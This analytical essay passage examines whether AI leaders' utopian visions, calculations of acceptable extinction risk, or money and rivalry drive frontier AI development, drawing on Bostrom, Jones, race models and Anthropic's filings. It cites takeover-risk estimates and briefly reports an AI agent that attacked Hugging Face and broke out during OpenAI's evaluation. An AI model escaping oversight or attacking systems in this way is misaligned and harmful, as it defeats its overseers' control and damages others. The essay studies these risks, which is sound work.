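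Other research suggests that a pleasant vision can make people do less. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments on American students in which imagining an idealised future lowered energy. In the first, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Systolic blood pressure, a rough measure of how energised the body is, fell by 1.7 points among those who kept to the fantasy and rose by 0.2 among those told to question it. In another, 40 students imagined the week ahead. Those told to imagine everything going well then rated their energy at 2.27 on a five-point scale, against 3.00 for those who imagined the week however they liked. A week later they also rated their week lower, at 5.74 out of 7 against 6.57. The effects or the samples are small, and some results only just reached statistical significance, so they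 deserve little weight on their own.

Gabriele Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, which means imagining the desired future and then the obstacles to it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 studies that combined it with if-then plans for each obstacle. The combination improved goal attainment by about a third of a standard deviation, or a quarter after correction for missing studies with weak results. The effect was close to zero in the two largest samples, which together included nearly 14,000 online learners.

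Amodei's essays happen to follow Oettingen's order, describing the good future in 2024 and the obstacles in 2026. His dislike of doomerism also fits her theory. She holds that contrasting a good future with the obstacles to it strengthens commitment only when people expect to succeed, and leads them to postpone or give up when they don't.

Later studies of utopian thinking have had mixed results. *From imagination to activism* describes several in which picturing a climate-friendly society made people readier to act, while *What could be?* cites one in which utopian thinking made climate campaigners less exhausted but had no effect on collective action. The closest thing to evidence about institutions is in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the more positive the economy page of *USA Today* was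 about the future in a given week, the more the Dow Jones index fell over the following week and month. This is a correlation, and a newspaper's optimism is very different from a company's safety policy.

These experiments are hard to apply to AI companies, whose staff have salaries, deadlines and rivals to keep them working whatever they daydream about. If positive fantasies made companies less energetic, the most utopian ones would build slowly, and they don't. More importantly, participants never had to choose between reaching a good future sooner and making it safer. The experiments measured how much people wanted to act, and a motivated engineer can put the extra effort into safeguards or into the next model. They make it plausible that a vision motivates people, but Amodei's argument also requires that it make them more careful.

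### Whether care becomes a reason to race

The leverage argument can justify joining the race as easily as restraint. If the risks depend on what people do, and the leading companies have the most influence over those risks, then every company that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to get ahead. Several companies can sincerely believe they are more trustworthy than their rivals, and as each tries to get ahead, it gives the others a reason to hurry.

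Amodei replies that staying out would achieve little. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote in January 2026, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The strength of this argument depends on how much slower the others would be, because an extra competitor takes that time away from safety work. When Anthropic held back the first Claude, it evidently thought that one company's release could change the pace for everyone. Amodei may believe that this was true in 2022 and no longer is because many more companies now compete, but Anthropic's own success is part of what changed.

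Amodei did see a way to slow down slightly: democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips, then use the resulting lead to build more carefully. He admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even this, and blamed the money, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. The critics say something similar about utopian visions, though the prize Amodei describes is trillions of dollars a year rather than the end of disease.

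The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Amodei's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. He admires Amodei's openness about the risks but objects that, after listing so many, Amodei still insists on pushing ahead. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He is especially appalled by the last paragraph of Amodei's essay, which talks of courage in the darkest circumstances and "no time to lose". He reads it as the words of a man who imagines himself as a superhero leading humanity to glory, which would make Amodei the kind of prophet he himself warned against in 2024.

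"Accelerationism" describes Anthropic's conduct better than it describes Amodei's argument. Andreessen, a real accelerationist, wants governments not to interfere, while Amodei asks for export controls and safety laws. But a company that keeps training stronger models speeds up AI development whatever laws it asks for. Häggström's reading of Amodei's character is a guess based on a few rousing sentences. His point about consent is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Amodei could answer that if Anthropic stopped, the public would have no more say over the companies that carried on, but even if that is true, Anthropic still doesn't have anyone's consent.

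Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, likes much of Amodei's essay but thinks it ends by affirming the race. He complains that Amodei doesn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Mowshowitz also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should assume that AI might be very hard to make safe until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but in 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

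The 2023 statement is about the assumption Anthropic should act on, while the 2026 statement comes from a passage about rules that governments impose on everybody, where Amodei worries about coercing people who may turn out to be right. A company could therefore hold itself to the stricter standard without contradicting itself. Still, Stewart has found a gap in the case for care, which includes no standard for how much evidence of danger should stop a company or how much evidence of safety should let it continue.

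Later in 2026 Amodei did call for slowing down, which is the position of "We Must Pace the Frontier". That call was consistent with every step of the leverage argument, but so was building at full speed in January.

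## The view that delay costs lives, and how promised benefits set the acceptable risk

Amodei argues for care but gives no figure for how much risk is too much. Other writers have tried to calculate one, and some of their answers are surprisingly high. They start from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, and a large enough benefit could justify a large risk.

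The fullest version of this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is better known for warning that AI could drive humanity extinct. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient has to weigh the risk of dying in surgery against the risk of dying from the disease, and may do better to wait if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if medicine stays as it is.

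Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach called the person-affecting view. He doesn't claim this is the whole of morality, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work.

### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, L1 the number they would have if the launch went well, and x the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people L1 more years with probability 1 − x, and otherwise none. It therefore raises life expectancy if

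(1 − x) × L1 > L0, which is the same as x < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L1, he imagines medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, so launching would raise life expectancy even if it had a 19-in-20 chance of killing everyone.

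Now suppose that AI improves medicine but doesn't affect ageing, and people gain only 20 years. L1 is then 60, and the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The technology is equally safe in both cases, and the acceptable risk of death rises from one in three to near certainty only because the imagined future is different.

Amodei's prediction of a doubled human lifespan falls between these two. Someone aged about 33 who expected to live to 146 would have 113 years left, which gives a risk threshold of about 65%. Amodei has never claimed that such a risk would be acceptable, but anyone who believed his forecast and cared only about average life expectancy would have to accept it if the alternative were never building superintelligence.

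### Waiting for a safer launch

Never building superintelligence isn't the only alternative to building it now, because a company or government could also wait until it was safer. In Bostrom's timing model the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile people go on dying at the usual rate. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

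(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. The top line is the cost of waiting, the deaths that a successful launch would have prevented. When safety research is faster, r is larger and it pays to hold out for a lower risk.

If the starting risk is 50% and research cuts it by only 1% a year, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula, because people would die waiting for a very small improvement. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best wait is about 20 months, by which time the risk is down to 1% and further delay would gain little. The longest waits come at intermediate rates. With a cut of 10% a year, the best wait is a little over nine years, and the risk at launch is 19%.

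Being able to wait also changes how much the promise matters. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to three promises. Its last column assumes that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Promised remaining life | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Launching now beats waiting if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19% |

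By Bostrom's mathematics, a leader who promises people 1,400 years of life can justify about three times as much risk as one who promises 20 extra years, but promising immortality justifies barely more risk than promising 1,400 years. A grand vision justifies recklessness only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. Otherwise, someone who expects an enormous benefit mainly wants to be sure of getting it, and so has a strong reason to launch carefully. This conclusion is close to Amodei's argument for care.

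In a further model, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety research advances steadily. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom supposes that this brings weeks or months of very rapid progress and about a year of fast progress, after which the easy problems run out. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best time to pause is after AGI is built but before it is widely deployed, and the pause should usually last months or a few years. In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up the development of AGI to reach the productive period sooner.

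This argument is the easiest part of the paper for a company to use, because it allows fast building now in return for caution later. It depends heavily on safety research being more productive late than early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the trade-off more generally. Later research may achieve more, and it has less time to go out of date. In one example, half of what researchers know about safety stops being useful each time AI capability rises by one unit. But anyone who waits for the better research has no protection against dangers that arrive before it.

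Bostrom's model leaves out those earlier dangers because it assumes that all the risk from AI comes at the moment of launch. He says that this is a simplification and that a real launch may be gradual. But the simplification matters. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out while OpenAI was still evaluating it. If a system can do serious harm before anyone has decided to deploy it, moving quickly in the stages before launch is dangerous too.

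A pause before launch may also be hard to achieve. A company can pause alone only while it is ahead, and Bostrom puts any lead at a few months at most. He shows that safety tests help by letting a developer launch early if the system passes and wait if it fails, but only if the people in charge act on the results. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as pushing the work towards less careful developers or becoming permanent. He concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

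### Wealth and longer lives

Bostrom's simplest calculations are about years of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer, and found that the answer depends on how quickly they stop caring about extra money. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024), AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Jones uses the model to work out when to switch the AI off.

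The rule is to stop once the value of a year of life, divided by average yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and gain less from another dollar.

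Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry about a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If people are more averse to risk (2 instead of 1 on a standard measure), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, which is below 6, so neither group should turn the AI on at all. The answer therefore depends heavily on the yearly risk, and Jones calls both figures "completely made up".

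In a second model, people choose between using AI and never using it, and the whole extinction risk comes at once. The more risk-averse group should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even for infinite wealth, they should accept only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can buy. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", whereas extra consumption soon loses its value.

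The leaders' promises therefore justify very different levels of risk. To a risk-averse person, the abundant intelligence and energy Altman promises would justify a risk of a few percentage points at most, while the doubled lifespan Amodei promises could justify a risk of more than 25%. A company that wants to defend a risky launch thus has good reason to talk about curing diseases, though this doesn't show that any company does so for that reason.

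The high thresholds also depend on people continuing to value extra years long after they would have stopped valuing extra money. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he accounts for this reluctance using estimates from health economics, the best waiting times get longer, but not dramatically. He also considers the view that a person who has lived for about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On that view, people should wait much longer. Bostrom thinks people find this view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

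Jones assumes in the first model that the economy doesn't grow without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. When Houlden (2024) allowed for ordinary growth of 2% a year in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, the best period for running the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in the most affected case.

### Counting future lives

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom made almost the opposite argument. He took the impersonal view and argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion equally valuable years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that future, or ten million years. Losing a decade, or even a thousand years, to safety research would matter very little by comparison.

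The two papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people. But moving from one to the other changes the acceptable delay from a few years to millions of years, even though the facts about AI stay the same. A promised utopia can therefore be a reason to wait, if someone imagines billions of happy descendants, or a reason to hurry, if they imagine a cure for their own illness.

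*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives two replies to the 2003 argument. The first is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and people would laugh at such reasoning in a debate about housing or war. The second is that AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own and spread through space, so the disaster, unlike an asteroid strike, would kill eight billion people without ending all intelligent life. This second reply helps only if an AI civilisation would be worth having, and most people would want to know much more about that civilisation before agreeing that it would be.

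The same essay argues that delaying AI by one year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that delaying it by ten years to cut the risk by one point would not. A rough count of lives supports both judgements. At 170,000 deaths a day, AI could prevent at most about 62 million deaths in a year, and each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points, or by less if AI would not prevent every death from the day of its launch. On these terms, the disagreement is about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. The essay argues that it would do very little, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through use, and Altman gives much the same reason for releasing AI early.

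Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gave more weight to the future, the acceptable risk fell towards zero if AI brought only wealth, but rose above 90% if AI also halved the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. But Jones compared using AI with never using it. If people could get the same long lives from a safer AI some decades later, the 2003 argument for waiting would apply again.

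### What the calculations leave out

Many people alive today want humanity to continue after them, but Bostrom gives that wish no weight in his calculations. He does consider love for particular people, but thinks it roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry it for hers. The wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to cancel it out. Häggström also objects that most people's preferences differ greatly from the ones Bostrom assumes. If asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he argues, most people would probably think the question mad and wouldn't accept even 1%.

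Even a modest wish of this kind changes the results a good deal. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

Jones also notes that in these models a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, since it leaves nobody to carry on. Jones accepts that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

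The surgery comparison is also misleading about consent. A heart patient agrees to the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. Häggström is struck that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. Bostrom could reply that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk. That is a fair objection to treating waiting as neutral, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the company that hopes to profit from the launch.

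People would also want different launch dates. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept more risk for growth. But AI company leaders such as Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg are very rich and in their early forties, so by these models they should be unusually patient. If they are in a hurry, the reason is probably not their own life expectancy. They may care about others who can't wait, or they may want profit and glory, which Bostrom mentions as possible motives. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) reports Jones's simpler suggestion that entrepreneurs may just be more willing to gamble than the average person.

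All these results assume that the benefits reach everyone. Suppose instead that only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and the rest live out their usual 40. The average is then 176 years, so the now-or-never rule still allows a 77% risk of extinction, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing.

The same calculation applies if everyone would benefit but the promise has only a one-in-ten chance of coming true. A vast promise can therefore justify an enormous risk even when it is very doubtful, which supports the critics' complaint about promises nobody can check. Doubt lowers the acceptable risk much more when the promise is smaller. If the 20 extra years have only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the threshold drops from 33% to about 5%. The calculations treat risk and benefit as separate numbers, though experiments suggest that people who hear more about a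 technology's benefits tend to judge it less dangerous.

Finally, people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom tests this possibility but doesn't build its likelihood into his main results. He accepts that it could change the answer completely. If people were confident that other means would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years. Some of that progress could come from narrower AI tools, such as the scientific systems that Hao favours.

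### The odds that AI leaders give

Altman told a technology conference in June 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", according to SIEPR. In July 2026, TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* reported that he thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but didn't rule it out.

Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, a figure quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". A colleague had just resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10%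 chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave higher odds in November 2026. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that building AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He also saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

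The next table shows what the models would allow at three of these risk levels. The two columns for Bostrom again assume that safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and the two for Jones use the more risk-averse group.

| Risk | Bostrom, 1,400 years promised | Bostrom, 60 years promised | Jones, growth only | Jones, growth and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 4 years | Don't use AI | Use AI |
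| 25% | Wait 3 years | Wait 13 years | Don't use AI | Use AI |
| 50% | Wait 9 years | Wait 20 years | Don't use AI | Don't use AI |

At a 10% risk, the most common figure, whether to launch depends entirely on the promised benefit. Someone who expects AI to end ageing may launch immediately, while someone who expects it only to make people rich shouldn't launch at all. At Christiano's 50%, none of the four promises justifies an immediate launch. Someone who takes the impersonal view would wait at all three risk levels for as long as waiting made AI noticeably safer.

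Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, reject even the 10% gamble. They point out that the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Bostrom would answer that, unlike delaying AI, closing a power station doesn't leave people to die of old age. But the comparison shows how far a 10% risk exceeds what societies usually tolerate, even from technologies that save lives.

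These odds are a weak basis for any calculation. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. They also measure different things. Amodei's estimate includes catastrophes that people could survive, the Anthropic researcher's covers ten years, and Christiano's even odds apply only to the fastest path. Jones's results can reverse when the yearly risk moves from 1% to 2%, so a range of 10 to 25% is too wide to settle much.

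Bostrom and Jones work out what would be rational for someone choosing on behalf of everyone. Companies don't decide that way, and one that pauses has to consider whether a rival will launch instead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this competition and finds that the developers who worry most about extinction and about their rivals' weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments and finds that pausing is in a government's own interest when the risk of catastrophe is high enough.

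## The view that money and rivalry decide

A company's own opinion of how much risk is worth taking may hardly matter when it has to worry that a rival will launch first. People who hold the fourth view think all the frontier AI companies are in this position. They regard the companies' essays about the future as advertising, and think the companies build fast because they need money and fear falling behind. On this view, the companies would build just as fast if nobody there had ever imagined the end of disease.

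This view combines two claims, that rivalry keeps companies from slowing down and that their utopian essays are salesmanship. Either could be true without the other. A leader might fully believe a utopian essay and still be unable to slow down because of rivals, or a company that could easily slow down might publish such essays purely as salesmanship.

### AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI serves the companies' commercial interests. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else.

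The argument works on investors because AI has improved largely through more data and computing power, which only a handful of companies can afford. Those companies have to keep raising money, and an AGI that always seems close gives investors a reason to keep paying. The argument works on governments because restraining a country's own companies seems pointless if someone is bound to build AGI. AI Now complains that the US government, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, instead did what it could to push American companies ahead. On this account, warnings of extinction also help the companies because they make AI look all-powerful.

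One of AI Now's examples is an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by its ability to create $100 billion in profits rather than, say, to cure disease. But a contract needs a condition that lawyers can check, so the definition doesn't show that OpenAI's staff wanted only profit.

AI Now also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars. Officials hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed even to meet its own goals. AI Now expected AGI to disappoint as well, citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. Progress since then makes that prediction look dated, but not the point about fundraising.

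### The bills

Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public shows how much money is involved. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures the company added to it on 2 November 2026. Revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing power obtained under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

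Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it isn't about to run out of money. But it has committed to paying for growth that hasn't happened yet, and it would still owe the money if it slowed down.

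Its larger competitors have made similar bets. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. The count includes 30-year leases and some spending unrelated to data centres, so it doesn't measure what the companies will soon spend on AI. Still, the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

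The best evidence that rivalry affects a safety choice is in Anthropic's business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A week later Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. So Anthropic tells investors that it needs a kind of progress that calls for extra precautions under its safety rules. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

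In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is some evidence that the company's talk is more than advertising, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that hides a known risk from investors can expect them to sue. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down so that it could claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

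Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence against this view. The company refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting this in court with mixed results, and it warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. Its stand may also win over some customers and recruits, but Anthropic seems to have accepted a real loss. But the dispute was about how people use AI, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic is willing to build it.

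### A race that needs no utopians

Rivalry can make AI dangerous even if nobody involved has a utopian vision. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

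Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with e and µ both equal to 1, start with safety at 0.9, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If one team cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the cut is worth making. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at a safety level of 0.5.

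The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster. Their choices reduced each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25, even though neither made a mistake at any step.

In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's skill settle on

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls with more teams or more enmity between them, and rises with µ, because at a higher µ skill matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners. If µ were 2 in the example, both teams would take every precaution.

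The chance that the race ends in disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this chance, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

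In the race model, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's skill. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. For two teams at full enmity, the average lead is a third, so the average safety level is also a third. Frontier AI companies can test each other's released models, so their situation is closer to this case than to the one where teams know nothing.

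The value of success doesn't appear in the formula because Armstrong and colleagues fix it at 1. A grander vision changes the result only if it changes enmity, e, which depends on who gets the benefits. Suppose success brings a benefit A to everyone, whoever achieves it, and a further benefit B to the winner alone. Then e = B / (A + B). Cures that everybody will get increase A, which lowers enmity and makes the race safer, while profits and a place in history increase B and make the race more dangerous.

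So a leader who sincerely believes in shared abundance should be less inclined to race. OpenAI followed this reasoning in its charter when it promised to stop competing with a careful rival. The visions that speed up a race are those in which it matters enormously who wins, for instance because the other side is reckless or authoritarian. A large prize of either kind could also attract more teams, which would raise the risk again.

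The model has one winner and one moment of danger, and no team can pause or stay out. It shows that rivalry is enough to produce recklessness, but not whether rivalry drives the actual companies.

### Why agreeing to slow down is hard

The two teams in the example would both gain from a binding promise to take every precaution. Real companies that want to make such a promise have to worry about antitrust law, which restricts competitors' agreements that leave customers worse off.

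On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the leaders had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also considers AI dangerous, and said it "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

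The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. But a company in the race model has no reason to slow down alone, so the remaining option is government action. Amodei had already written that it would be helpful for the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. A court may well decide that agreeing with an essay in public isn't an illegal deal, but the prospect of a lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of such talks.

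The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is the closest public evidence to insiders saying that rivalry determines the pace of AI development. But the signatories were asking for government help, so they had a reason to stress how little their companies could do alone.

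An American agreement wouldn't bind developers in China, but in the race model it would still reduce the risk considerably. If four of five hostile teams acted as one, only two competitors would remain, and the risk in the table's first column would fall from 80% to 50%. Competition with China therefore explains why a slowdown might be incomplete much better than it explains why there should be no slowdown at all.

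AI Now is suspicious of the China argument. It thinks warnings about all-powerful AI encourage the idea of an arms race, which officials then use to justify tighter export controls. But Chinese developers are real competitors, and a company can fear a rival and still find it convenient to mention it.

### Whether visions create the interests they serve

In the race model, the prize, the number of teams and their enmity are fixed inputs. Scholars who study imaginaries ask where these come from. Barkett objects that the advertising explanation assumes the companies' interests existed before the vision. An executive who writes about transforming civilisation is helping to invent the role of authorised steward of humanity's technological future, which the company then has an interest in keeping.

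Barkett's argument is most convincing about the early years. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, there was no AGI market to compete for. It wrote in the announcement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit or damage society. Its first recruits may have hoped to get rich one day, but that hope would have depended on already believing that something like AGI was possible.

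The argument is less convincing about investors now. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Anthropic could be one of three American companies to go public that year at more than $1 trillion, a valuation at which no company had ever listed on a US exchange. Investors wouldn't pay that much for current sales alone, so they must share some picture of the future, but it could be an ordinary sales forecast. An investor with no interest in curing disease still has good reason to buy when revenue grows twelvefold in a year.

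Visions can also help companies win legal permission to regulate themselves. Barkett cites the scholar Ferretti, who argues that governments left so much of AI's regulation to the companies because the companies had persuaded them that no one else knew enough to do it. If so, companies are free to race partly because of the vision they presented.

A vision can change what a company's directors legally owe to its owners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity", among other things. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it very hard to force Anthropic to go faster.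 If it races anyway, the pressure must come from its need for capital, customers and staff, or from the founders' own belief that they ought to be in front. That belief would also be a vision, but it would hardly restrain the company.

Barkett's main finding, that Altman and Amodei argue alike because they hold similar positions, is also what someone who believes in incentives would expect.

If incentives decide safety choices, companies in the same position should accept similar risks and build at a similar pace, whatever future their leaders imagine. They can be expected to slow down mainly when they would lose little by it or when their rivals have to slow down too. If visions have an independent influence, companies in the same position but with different visions should behave differently, and occasionally one should give up an advantage that its rivals would take.

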